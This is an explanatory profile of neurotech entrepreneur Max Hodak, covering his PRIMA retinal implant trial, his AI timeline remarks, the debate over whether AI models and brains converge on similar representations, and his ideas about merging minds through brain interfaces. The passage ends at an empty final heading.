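# Max Hodak on the pace of AI, the world after it and the future of humans

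## Who Max Hodak is and where he has spoken about AI

Max Hodak is an American biomedical engineer and entrepreneur who works on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the nervous system, write signals into it, or do both. In 2016 he co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with Elon Musk, and he was its president until early 2021. He now heads Science Corporation, which launched a retinal implant called PRIMA in Europe in July 2026. He has worked in software, laboratory automation and neural devices rather than AI research, but he has spoken publicly about how fast AI will advance, what will become of biological humans and how dangerous the change may be. He bases much of what he says on his experience of connecting machines to brains.

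### From software to the brain

Hodak started programming at six and still calls software his deepest skill, according to TechCrunch's December 2025 article *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder*. He traces his interest in the brain to fifth grade, when he saw *The Matrix*, a film about people who unknowingly live in a simulated world. In Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*, he explains that he concluded from the film that the brain is the only thing that really matters, because technology that acts on it directly could stand in for everything else.

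At Duke University, Hodak talked his way into the laboratory of Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of BCIs who has since become a public critic of the companies selling them. The group rarely took undergraduates, but he got in through an independent study in the chemistry department, he recalls in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026), and from 2008 he worked on decoding the brain activity of primates. Another student job required him to press a button on an instrument every three hours for three days, which led him to found Transcriptic, a robotic laboratory where scientists could run experiments over the internet. It had millions of dollars in revenue when he stepped down as chief executive in 2017. He concedes that it never fulfilled its promise in the years that followed, an experience that showed him how slow biology is to automate.

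Hodak came to Neuralink through an email from Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Altman asked who should run a BCI company for Musk, who wanted a way for people to keep up with AI. Hodak first suggested some friends at MIT, then an hour later put himself forward. He managed the company day to day. Kahn and Vanian (2022) reported in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* that former employees described an increasingly strained relationship between him and Musk as Neuralink fell behind schedule. On 1 May 2021 Hodak tweeted that he had left a few weeks earlier. When someone replied that it seemed too early for a leader to go, with no product on the market, he answered "Same", from which Kahn and Vanian concluded that he had not chosen to leave. He founded Science Corporation the same year with three former Neuralink colleagues.

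### What a brain-computer interface does

The brain, enclosed in the skull, senses the world and controls the body through twelve pairs of cranial nerves, including the optic nerve, and thirty-one pairs of spinal nerves. Hodak compares these nerves to an API, the defined set of connections through which one program exchanges data with another. On this view, "reality is whatever spikes are on the cranial and spinal nerves" (a spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires), so a device that put the right signals on all of these nerves could supply any sensory world. This is a simplification, because hormones and drugs also reach the brain through the blood, but it works well enough for the senses and movement.

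Most BCI companies today read signals from the brain. Electrodes in the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands down to the spine, pick up neurons whose firing follows hand position or joint force, and software turns that firing into cursor movement. The brain also adapts to the software. Hodak says that in the first such experiments, researchers set a rule that one neuron's firing moved the cursor up and another's moved it down, and the subject learned to use it.

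Researchers have done this in people since the late 1990s. Hodak told TechCrunch that it is a "legitimate criticism" of BCI companies that they do no new neuroscience. He said Neuralink's real advance was a device small and low-power enough for surgeons to close the skin over it, which removed the risk of infection. He estimates that motor implants transmit about 10 bits per second, compared with about 20 for typing and about 40 for speech, and says he would not have brain surgery for that.

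Writing signals in is harder, because the device has to produce activity that the brain can interpret. In the retina, for example, about 150 million rods and cones detect light and pass their signals to 100 million bipolar cells, which feed 1.5 million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The signal still resembles a picture in the bipolar cells, but by the ganglion cells the retina has compressed it into edges, relative motion and colour, in a code that nobody knows how to reproduce. An earlier company, Second Sight, stimulated the ganglion cells, and its patients saw separate flashes that they had to piece together into a letter. Science Corporation considered both layers and chose to stimulate the bipolar cells.

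### PRIMA and its trial

PRIMA is for people with geographic atrophy, the advanced form of age-related macular degeneration in which the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina die. Daniel Palanker of Stanford University invented the technology, the French company Pixium Vision developed it, and Science Corporation bought it in 2024. In the onstage interview transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), Hodak gives Palanker much of the credit.

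A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket processor adjusts the contrast and brightness and enlarges the image if the wearer wants. A projector in the glasses then sends the image into the eye thirty times a second in near-infrared light, which people cannot see. The light lands on a silicon chip that a surgeon has placed under the retina. The chip is 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, with 378 pixels. Each pixel works like a tiny solar panel, producing a pulse of current when light falls on it, and a longer pulse looks brighter. The current excites the nearby bipolar cells, and the signal then takes its natural route through the ganglion cells and the optic nerve. Wearers see in black and white in a small central window, and they keep their own side vision because the lenses are transparent.

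Holz, Le Mer and colleagues reported the main trial in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). Surgeons at 17 sites in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people with an average age of 79. There was no comparison group, and everyone knew who had the implant. The trial compared each patient's sight before and after surgery. Thirty-two people took the test at twelve months. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Twenty-six of the 32 (81%, 95% confidence interval 64 to 93%) could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before. The average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines, and the largest was 59. Without their glasses, the same people saw no better than they had at the start, so the gain is hard to attribute to chance or to a change in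 the disease.

Much of that gain depends on the zoom. Without magnification and image processing, average acuity through the implant was 20/417, which is the limit set by the pixel size and roughly what the patients' remaining side vision could already resolve. Patients saw more detail when the image was enlarged, by up to twelve times, and its contrast adjusted. Holz and colleagues point out that ordinary magnifiers and implanted telescopes typically achieve a smaller gain of about 12 letters and rely on the healthy retina around the damage, whereas PRIMA returns an image to the blind area itself. Thirty of the 32 patients perceived light there.

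The surgery led to 26 serious adverse events, and half of the 38 participants had at least one. The events included six cases of raised pressure in the eye, five breaks at the edge of the retina, four bleeds beneath it and three holes in its centre. The investigators classed four events as severe and none as life-threatening. Of the 21 events that occurred in the first two months, 20 resolved within two months. The area of dead retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and 2.5 in the untreated ones, a difference the investigators attribute to the operation. At home, 27 of the 32 reported reading letters, numbers or words with the device. A questionnaire on how poor sight affects daily life showed no change, though the trial was too small to detect one reliably.

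According to the paper, Science Corporation designed the study and analysed the data, which an independent safety board then reviewed. TechCrunch reports that Pixium started the trial and Science Corporation completed it. The abstract of the journal's final version, *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), lists the company as a funder alongside a research centre at Moorfields in London.

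Hodak has somewhat overstated the result in public. Science Corporation told TechCrunch that 80% of patients could read again, two letters at a time, and Hodak spoke of restoring the ability to read "fluently". In the trial, about 80% of patients gained ten letters on a chart, and patients reported in a survey that they were reading at home. He was more exact with Arena Magazine, saying that the average patient went from reading no letters to reading the fifth line, and that the best read the whole chart. He also believes this trial was the first to create a coherent image in a blind person's mind, although three of the five people in PRIMA's earlier trial reliably recognised sequences of letters.

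Still, an editorial in the same journal called PRIMA "the first treatment to restore vision" in advanced geographic atrophy (Optometry Times, *PRIMA retinal implant found to restore vision in patients with advanced GA*, 2026). On 22 July 2026, Science Corp. (2026) announced the European launch, with the American approval process under way and the first commercial implants expected in Germany. Nine days later, Zeh (2026) reported in *Neuer Chip fürs Auge holt Teil der Sehkraft zurück* that doctors there can now use the implant in regular care.

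Hodak argues from PRIMA and other implants that people are better at engineering the brain than at discovering drugs. He reasons that a drug for blindness has to correct whatever went wrong in the cell, which differs from disease to disease, while an implant only has to carry the information past the damage. His other examples are cochlear implants for deafness, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and Neuralink's motor implants. These are all successes, and he gives no count of failed neural devices, which would include Second Sight's, to compare with the failed drugs. PRIMA also feeds a signal in at the very start of the visual pathway and leaves the brain to do the rest, so it is good evidence that implants can replace a lost input. It is much weaker evidence that they can add to the brain or change how it works, which Hodak himself describes as something the field has hardly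 reached.

### The biohybrid interface

His larger hopes depend on a different device. The brain has no free space, so anything a surgeon pushes into it destroys some tissue. Hodak thinks the damage is well worth it for someone who is paralysed or blind, but it rules out scaling electrodes to millions or billions of channels. His alternative starts from the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million fibres that joins the brain's two halves. He reasons that if the brain evolved a new high-capacity connection, it would do so by growing a nerve.

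Science Corporation's planned biohybrid interface would communicate with the brain through added living neurons. Technicians make the neurons from stem cells, engineered so that light can activate them and the immune system does not recognise them, which would let one cell line serve every patient. They load the neurons into the wells of a small, waffle-like grid. A surgeon lays the grid on the surface of the brain with the neurons facing down. The neurons then grow axons and dendrites, the fibres that send and receive signals, into the tissue below and connect with the neurons there.

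The patient's own neurons keep their original genes. Hodak says that if the graft dies, the patient should be more or less where they were before. As a safeguard, he says, the engineered cells are built to die if the patient takes a vitamin that people would not otherwise take.

The evidence so far is from mice and comes from the company. In one test, the device used light to activate the implanted neurons, and the mice had to move left or right in response to get a reward. Five of nine learned to do it, so grafted neurons can deliver at least a simple signal that an animal can act on. This is still a very long way from millions of channels. In March 2026 Hodak said that the technology was not yet in humans, though he expects it to be available to patients in need by 2035.

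### What he has said about AI, and where

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

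Hodak's remarks on these subjects are scattered and mostly spoken. He had given "relatively few interviews", according to the podcast Core Memory, which visited him at his company's headquarters. He appeared on the Moonshots podcast in May 2025. In December 2025 he gave two interviews in front of audiences, "Can The Brain Merge With Artificial Intelligence?" and the conversation with TechCrunch, and published a post on his blog, "The binding problem", about how the activity of many separate neurons becomes one experience. The Arena profile is undated, but it mentions the trial results of late 2025 and a European launch planned for "this summer". The Y Combinator interview followed on 9 March 2026, and one with Scientific American in June. He also returned to Core Memory for a live recording, which ended with the question of what will surprise people most by 2035.

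Only the blog post is Hodak's own prose. Software transcribed the December onstage interview and an AI model then edited the text, so the wording may not be exactly his. The transcript of the Y Combinator interview is also machine-made. In it he discusses the idea that "we have to merge unions and machines", where he evidently said "humans". TechCrunch and Arena quote only parts of what he said, and Arena's profile is openly admiring. His interviewers mostly ask about implants, with AI as a related subject, and he says nothing about technical methods of alignment in the onstage, TechCrunch, Arena or Y Combinator conversations.

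He also has money at stake. By December 2025 Science Corporation had raised $260 million. He estimated that a PRIMA procedure would cost $200,000 at first and that the company would be profitable at 50 patients a month, or $120 million a year. His investors are paying for a future in which BCIs matter as much as AI, so his claims about what implants will do need more outside support than his claims about AI, where his stake is less direct. But some of what he says goes against his interest. He calls implantation "very serious" brain surgery and does not expect healthy 30-year-olds to have it soon.

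## How fast he expects AI to advance, and why

In five interviews between February 2025 and June 2026, Hodak gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, only for the limit of his own foresight. He told the neuroscientist David Eagleman, in *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (2025), that he had an "event horizon somewhere between 2030 and 2035" and could not see beyond it. In March 2026, he told Y Combinator that the limit was 2035 and said he still had a sense of the next few years.

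He is more certain that AGI will come than he is about when. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), he said that "AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) are definitely happening" and that it was almost impossible to overestimate their impact. He does not say that he expects both before 2035, though that would be a natural inference, since they are the most likely reason he can't see past that year. He has still speculated beyond it. He told Eagleman that *Pantheon*, an animated series about uploaded minds, was probably the best fictional depiction he had seen of how the next fifteen years, to 2040, might go.

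In December 2025 he said that 2035 "will be a very, very different world than 2025". He added that AI progress, though much better known than BCI progress, was "still not priced in", according to the transcript *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*. Traders use the phrase for news that a share price does not yet reflect, but Hodak named no market or price. When he repeated it in March, he explained it by saying that people still don't appreciate what is coming.

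He also told Y Combinator that "we're firmly in the takeoff era now". He had said nearly the same to Eagleman thirteen months earlier, adding that this was hardly a contrarian view in Silicon Valley. Forecasters often use "takeoff" more narrowly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the scenario *AI 2027*, ties it to the full automation of work on AI, and he places it in the future. Hodak says takeoff began with the Industrial Revolution, so we can infer little about the next five years from his claim that we are in it.

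### The Industrial Revolution

The reason Hodak gives most often is a comparison with industrialisation. He told Y Combinator that for several thousand years life stayed fundamentally more or less the same, and people hardly had a concept of progress. They could not have imagined how the first ten or fifteen years of the steam engine would change their lives, and he feels that the next fifteen years are similarly hard to imagine.

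Hodak dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to the "late 1800s". Historians usually put it in Britain around 1760, so he is about a century late, though he may have meant the late 1700s. The slow spread of the steam engine is a bigger problem for his argument. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, James Watt's better one went into commercial use in 1776, and the first public railway to run steam locomotives opened in 1825. Someone who lived through the first fifteen years of either engine would have seen mines drained more cheaply and little change in daily life. This history supports Hodak's view that a technology can end up changing almost everything in ways nobody can foresee at the start, but it is evidence against the change coming quickly.

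In June 2026, he went further in Scientific American's *Max Hodak*, saying that the new industrial revolution is opening up a future as far ahead of the present as the present is of preindustrial societies. He gave no date, but if that future arrived within the fifteen years he mentioned to Y Combinator, a change of that size, which took roughly 250 years the first time, would happen about 17 times as fast.

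Other people make comparisons on this scale. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's does from the hunter-gatherer era. She argues in Wilbin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, that AI would cause this by automating all intellectual activity, producing 10,000 years' worth of progress in 25 years. *AI 2027*, in the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that superhuman AI will have more impact in a decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

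Hodak comes closest to explaining the pace he expects when he tells Scientific American that AI is accelerating progress in many fields, with new chances to transform the treatment of cancer, heart disease and neurodegeneration. He does not argue that AI will speed up AI research, a claim on which many forecasts of short timelines depend.

Part of his case is personal impression. He told Y Combinator biotechnology used to be so slow that you could easily spend ten years on one thing, but it no longer feels incremental to him. He also tests language models informally by asking which cells a type of neuron connects to, then picking one of those and asking again, trying to trace a path through the brain. He says each generation of models does this better. This is first-hand evidence from someone who knows the subject, but the test measures knowledge of anatomy, and he gives no scores.

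### What AI models and brains have in common

His more technical argument is about representations, the patterns of activity that encode things in a brain or an AI model. In the motor cortex, only a couple of connections away from the muscles, representations are easy to interpret. Deeper in the brain they become abstract. Hodak describes a region of the temporal lobe that holds a map of objects, where a long list of numbers gives the position of each object, such as a vase, the Eiffel Tower or a zebra. AI researchers call such a map a latent space. Hodak says that image models, and even language models, develop representations that look a lot like the brain's.

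In the December interview he based this on what he called an empirical finding, and named its source, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024). The paper proposes that as neural networks grow larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. It suggests that this happens because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the reality behind their data. The title alludes to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Hodak concluded that the models are learning "something kind of deep about the universe" and that work on AI is on the right track.

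Researchers measure the similarity by checking which items each model puts close together. They can't compare the numbers directly, because each model has its own. Suppose two models each place four pictures on a line. Model A puts a cat at 1, a dog at 2, a car at 8 and a lorry at 9. Model B puts the cat at 50, the dog at 40, the lorry at 15 and the car at 10. None of the numbers match, but in both models the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. The models agree on the nearest neighbour of all four pictures, so they score 1. If the cat and the car were white and the dog and the lorry were brown, a model that paired the pictures by colour would score 0 against either of them.

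The usual version of this measure takes each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both models, works out what share the models have in common, and averages over the items. It needs a large set of items, since with only four pictures a random arrangement would match a third of the time. It also does not measure how far apart items are. In model A the two animals are as far apart as the two vehicles, while in model B they are twice as far apart, and the score is still perfect.

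Researchers now disagree about how much models have in common beyond which data points they place close together. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue for a weaker, "Aristotelian" version, in which capable models converge only on these local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports them. It found that models agree more robustly on neighbours than on distances, even when distances are measured along the curved surface on which the data lie. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), by contrast, starts from earlier work suggesting that distances stay consistent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points to a more serious limit, which is that the trend that made the hypothesis famous, in which better models are also more alike, appears only with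 the nearest-neighbour measure.

The models may also be alike because they learned from similar material. Hodak stresses that they converge despite different data sets, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which overlap between data sets and tasks contributed to the convergence. Models that learned from the same material could also share its mistakes.

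*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same reality. An internal state that becomes active for horses and also for cows seen in the dark could stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark", and finding the same state in a second model would not settle which. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses its representations in a task.

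All of this evidence compares AI models with one another. Testing Hodak's claim that they have found "the same things that the brain has figured out" also requires recordings from brains. Gröger and colleagues cite one such comparison, by Schrimpf and colleagues from 2018. But the researcher Aran Nayebi points out in Middlebrooks (2025), *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, that even two brains of the same species differ in the same area when they respond to the same stimulus. A model therefore cannot be expected to match one brain more closely than another brain does.

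Neuroscientists also disagree about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Hodak said on Moonshots that they are "a pretty good explanation for cortex". Anthony Zador says they bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in the brain (Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*). Both could be partly right, because machines built differently can still develop similar maps. But similar maps are weak evidence for Hodak's claim, which was about how the cortex works.

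Even if the representations in AI models and brains were completely similar, that would not show how fast AI will advance, because the similarity concerns what a trained model has learned. The pace depends on factors such as computing power, data, better algorithms and how much of the research AI can do. Superintelligence would also require models to go beyond the representations that brains already have. If models are approaching those representations, that alone is no reason to expect them to go further.

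Similar representations do not guarantee similar abilities either. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models before and after they reached a decision, on a scale where 1 means their representations have the same structure. The score was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it. The models represented a problem in much the same way but then handled it differently. Hodak claims only that AI is on the right track, and the evidence fits that claim better than it fits any timetable.

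He uses the same argument against people who call language models "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Hodak told Y Combinator that people who still say this "just don't know what they're talking about". Structured representations are evidence against the idea that a model only repeats word sequences, but an autocomplete could have them too. According to work cited in *Convergence Without Understanding*, training a model to predict the next word itself encourages it to organise concepts this way. AI has also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which is better evidence for Hodak because it had no existing proof to repeat.

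Hodak says that ten years ago his field expected AI researchers to learn a lot from neuroscience, but "it's really been the other way around". Many neuroscientists have moved to AI, where he thinks they are still basically doing neuroscience, on a system that is much easier to study. Anyone with access to a model can read every unit in it, whereas progress on the brain is limited by how many neurons an implant can reach. Zador partly agrees, and calls transformers almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and AI.

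Hodak told Moonshots in 2025 that transformers need something more for agency that is "interesting or dangerous", because the loops people run them in still get their goals from a human prompt. He did not say what was missing or how long it would take to find. AI agents have since become far better at working unsupervised for long stretches.

### What could slow things down

The obstacles Hodak talks about are in American science and medicine. He told Scientific American in June 2026 that even dying patients can wait years to receive a treatment after there is clear evidence that it is worth trying. Companies put whole programmes on hold while they wait for regulators. Factories take years to design and build, while competitors abroad increasingly do it in months. He thinks that without reform, the most advanced therapies could all be happening elsewhere within a decade, and Americans would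 have to travel for them.

He was milder about the regulator itself when he spoke to Arena Magazine. He said staff at the Food and Drug Administration "care a lot and work hard" and called the agency "necessarily conservative". He stands to gain from faster reviews, since his company needs the agency's approval to sell PRIMA in the United States. That doesn't make the delays less real, but he says nothing in the interview about the harm a slow review can prevent.

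He also worries about public support. People struggling to pay for rent and groceries do not want to hear about money for distant research, and many see scientific progress as a distraction or even a threat to their interests. He partly blames scientists for failing to explain that technology makes things affordable. If scientists lose public support, he expects them to lose funding and favourable rules as well.

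All of this affects how soon AI's results reach people, not how fast AI models are built, since the models need no clinical trials. It still fits poorly with his time horizon, because a drug that AI designs in 2032 could still be in trials in 2035. AI itself has so far spread with fewer obstacles. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker says adoption looks extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expect "don't seem to exist in practice so far".

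### How his horizon compares with other forecasts

To people who forecast AI for a living, 2035 now looks late. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In October the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November Digg reported that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%.

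Opinions differ on how fast AI will advance. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, covers soaring AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also how badly AI still ran a business, and it gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible. Expectations for the economy differ even more. At 10% annual growth, an economy doubles in about seven years. The Epoch AI speakers joke that suggesting this rate by 2035 will sound insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI researchers.

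Anyone can check Legg's forecast in 2028 because it has a date and a probability, but Hodak's can't be checked that way because he never says what would count as a "very, very different world". His remark that AI was not priced in is easier to test, because it can be compared with past forecasts. Kokotajlo already expected fast progress, yet within three months he moved his date for the automated coder more than a year earlier. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed past forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Both fit Hodak's remark, though he never said how far he thought people's expectations lagged.

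## What he thinks becomes of humans

AGI forecasts are about intelligence, which Hodak thinks is only half of what a brain does. "The brain is intelligent and it's conscious," he told TechCrunch in December 2025. He argued that intelligence doesn't depend on what a system is made of, because both brains and GPUs (the chips that run AI models) have it. He expects AI research to ultimately produce superintelligent machines and BCI research to produce conscious ones. In March 2026 he told Y Combinator that once people understand how the brain produces experience, they could build machines that are both superintelligent and conscious, and become part of them through very high-bandwidth connections.

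Hodak does not picture humans and machines as two populations, one of which simply overtakes the other. He says the more immediate purpose of brain-computer interfaces is to help people live longer, though he sees some merit in the common idea that people will get implants to keep up with AI.

### Keeping the brain and replacing the rest

Hodak pointed out in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* that medicine has reduced deaths from heart disease and cancer, but everyone still dies of something. He would rather bypass these diseases than cure them. He reasons that if doctors can connect to the brain and keep it healthy, the other organs become replaceable. He said he would be "pretty disappointed if I'm murdered by my heart or my pancreas", since he regards both as support for the brain.

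Hodak told Y Combinator about a case he had read in *The Lancet* roughly ten years earlier. A 17-year-old in Boston was waiting for new lungs, and a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body was keeping him alive. He did homework, played video games and saw friends. Then a complication cost him his place on the transplant list. He could live on the machine but not leave intensive care, which cost half a million dollars a month. His doctors stopped changing the machine's filter, it clotted a week later, and he died. Science Corporation's smallest project, Vessel, aims to shrink such machines until a patient like him could take one home as a backpack. Hodak sees Vessel and the company's implants as one project. He says nobody wants to be a brain in a hospital bed, so a brain on life support also needs sight, hearing, balance and movement.

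None of this stops the brain from ageing. A new heart does not treat Alzheimer's disease, and an implant that replaces a lost input cannot bring back memories lost when brain cells die. Hodak does not explain how doctors would keep a brain healthy for much longer than they can now, and much of that work would seem to depend on drug discovery, which he says humans are bad at. The closest he comes to an answer is the biohybrid interface. Arena Magazine reports that he hopes it will restore abilities lost to stroke, and later add patches of cortex "pre-trained to have some reasoning capability". New cortex might take over a lost skill, but it would not contain the old memories.

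Hodak told Y Combinator that the first people to live to a thousand may well be alive now, and that there may be many of them. The longest life on record is 122 years. Someone whose risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, would have a 37% chance of reaching a thousand. So medicine would have to keep the risk from rising with age for centuries, in the brain as well as the rest of the body. The treatments need not come soon, because a child born this year could wait eighty years for them, so nobody will be able to show Hodak wrong for a long time.

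### The binding problem

A person could live longer with a machine attached without becoming part of it, because the machine could send messages to the brain without any of its own activity entering the person's experience. To tell whether the person had become part of the machine, one would need to know what makes activity part of an experience. Hodak's blog post "The binding problem" addresses this question.

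He starts from the claim that everything a person sees, hears or thinks is brain activity. That activity is spread over billions of neurons and over time, yet people do not experience their neurons one by one. Each half of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field, yet people see a single field. He asks how this separate activity becomes one experience, and what limits that experience to one person's neurons, leaving out those of the person in the next chair.

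His proposal borrows from engineering the idea of a feedback controller, which measures how far something has drifted from a target and pushes it back, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Hodak suggests that the brain has a controller that spends energy to hold a representation in place, and that this marks the bounds of the experience. He gives roles in this process to two rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, alpha (about 8 to 12 cycles a second) and gamma (above about 30). Neuroscientists often link gamma to the local processing of what a person sees or hears, and alpha to control from higher brain areas, so rhythms like these could plausibly serve a controller and the content it controls.

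The obvious difficulty is that feedback controllers are very common. A thermostat uses energy to hold a state in place, and the brainstem keeps blood pressure steady without anyone feeling it happen. The proposal needs a strict account of what counts as a representation, or some further condition, to exclude these. Hodak puts his certainty at "medium-low", which seems fair. His hopes for merging require only that there be some physical mechanism that engineers could learn to extend, not this particular one.

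### From two hemispheres to three

Hodak thinks a person's experience can be extended because of how the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's halves, works. "Binding happens across that cable, and that cable is just electrical pulses," he told Arena Magazine. If one cable can join two halves into one experience, another might join a third part. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* he spoke of adding a "third hemisphere", or connecting one over a network, which would change where a person begins and ends. Asked how far off this was, he said probably not next year but "within the next decade", then added more cautiously that it was very possible people would work it out in a meaningful way by then.

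He told TechCrunch that the new border might enclose four hemispheres, a device or a whole group of people. He speculated about "dyads, like the next step up in marriage", and about giant superorganisms that correspond to world cultures. He does not know how people will use such devices but is fairly confident that someone will build them.

His best example is a natural one, Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006. Their heads are joined, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals. According to *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024), each twin can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone has touched the other's body. Krista dislikes certain foods and reacts when Tatiana eats them. Each can also move some limbs that the other's brain controls. The twins say they can talk to each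 other inside their heads, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this. Hodak told Y Combinator that the twins have done tasks in which they coordinate without speaking, but that nobody has studied them in the depth he would like.

The twins are good evidence that sensory information can pass from one brain to another through a bridge of living tissue and be used there. They are much weaker evidence of a single shared experience. When both react to the same taste, they could be sharing one experience or having two matching ones, and no behavioural test can distinguish these. Hodak recognises this problem and asks whether the bridge only transmits information or binds the two brains as the corpus callosum binds two hemispheres. He also asks whether a twin sees the other's view as extra visual field or as something more like imagination. These questions are more careful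 than his comment to Arena Magazine that the case "really reduces" consciousness to a classical electronic device. He also says that the twins can tell their own inner voices apart, which suggests that they are still two people, and that people can share a great deal through such a connection without merging.

Unlike an adult patient, the twins also grew up with their bridge. Hodak himself says that the connections between brain areas are hard to change after certain periods in early life. He gives the example of people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults and could not make sense of what they saw. He also says that people can learn within minutes to control almost any neuron in their cortex if they see a light that tracks its firing. But that kind of learning uses existing wiring. For a third hemisphere to work, the adult brain would have to accept a new part and organise itself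 around it.

### What happens when surgeons cut the cable

If the callosum binds the two halves of an experience, cutting it should produce two experiences. Surgeons have cut it in people with severe epilepsy, and the early results seemed to show this. When researchers showed a word to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient said they had seen nothing, but their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out the matching object.

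Later experiments made the picture less clear. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed them and found that most patients cannot say whether two pictures match if one is on the left and the other on the right. But patients can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and report where it was, with either hand or in words. Action is therefore partly unified even though perception is largely split. A patient could have two conscious agents who coordinate, or one who receives a disjointed stream of perceptions, like a film with the sound out of step. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet settle which is true.

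Theories of consciousness give different answers. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) sets the bounds of an experience by how much information a system integrates (Φ). In its simplified model, cutting the callosal connections turns one large system into two smaller ones. A third system, with a much lower Φ, still spans both through the deeper parts of the brain. By contrast, *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) holds that the unity of the mind is only apparent and that the callosum is not essential to it. Zohny and Savulescu note that people born without a callosum have relatively few problems, so the brain can find other routes if it starts early enough. Hodak's claim that binding happens across the cable is therefore a hypothesis, though he presented it to Arena Magazine as settled.

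A more recent result helps his case. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared a man who had kept about one centimetre of his callosum, at the back, with three patients whose callosum had been cut completely. The researchers expected the remaining fibres to carry only vision. But when they asked him to count fingers at the edge of his view, name objects by touch, copy patterns with blocks and make gestures on command, he performed as if his whole callosum were intact. The other three showed the usual disconnection. If the fibres were spread evenly along a callosum seven centimetres long, one centimetre would hold nearly 30 million of its 200 million fibres. So a new connection might need far fewer fibres than the natural one, though still vastly more than the 378 pixels of PRIMA. However, the tests measured what the man could do,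 not whether he had a single, unified experience. His hemispheres had also been connected for 22 years before the operation, and he was first tested almost six years after it, which gave his brain time to reorganise.

### Whether a radio link would do

Hodak's idea of connecting a hemisphere over a network assumes that only the pulses matter. If that is right, electronics that delivered the same pulses to the same cells at the same times would work as well as a nerve. If binding depends instead on something in the tissue, such as the electric fields around neurons, a radio link could carry every pulse and still leave two separate experiences. No experiment has settled this. Zohny and Savulescu note that the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested such a link more than forty years ago, using an implant that would turn brain activity into microwaves.

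Delay would limit how far apart two people could be and still share an experience, even if only the pulses matter, because a feedback controller works badly when its corrections arrive late. Light in a glass fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to get from San Francisco to New York, so a signal and its reply take at least 40. One cycle of a gamma rhythm at 40 cycles a second lasts 25 milliseconds, and one of alpha lasts about 100. If Hodak's controller had to respond within a gamma cycle, two people on opposite coasts could not share an experience, though two people in the same room might. If it only had to respond within an alpha cycle, the distance might not matter.

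Existing links between human brains are far too slow and carry far too little information to test any of this. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a block should rotate. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, a single bit of information, and a magnetic pulse over the visual area of a third person's brain passed it on. Faster systems can now decode intended speech at 62 to 78 words a minute, but they display the words on a screen rather than sending them to another brain.

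Zohny and Savulescu argue that if two people merged quickly and completely, it could be a kind of death for both, with a new person in their place. If they merged gradually, the memories and intentions that make up each identity might continue. Hodak's phrase about redrawing the border of a brain covers both cases, so it leaves open whether the original people would survive.

### Seeing it for yourself

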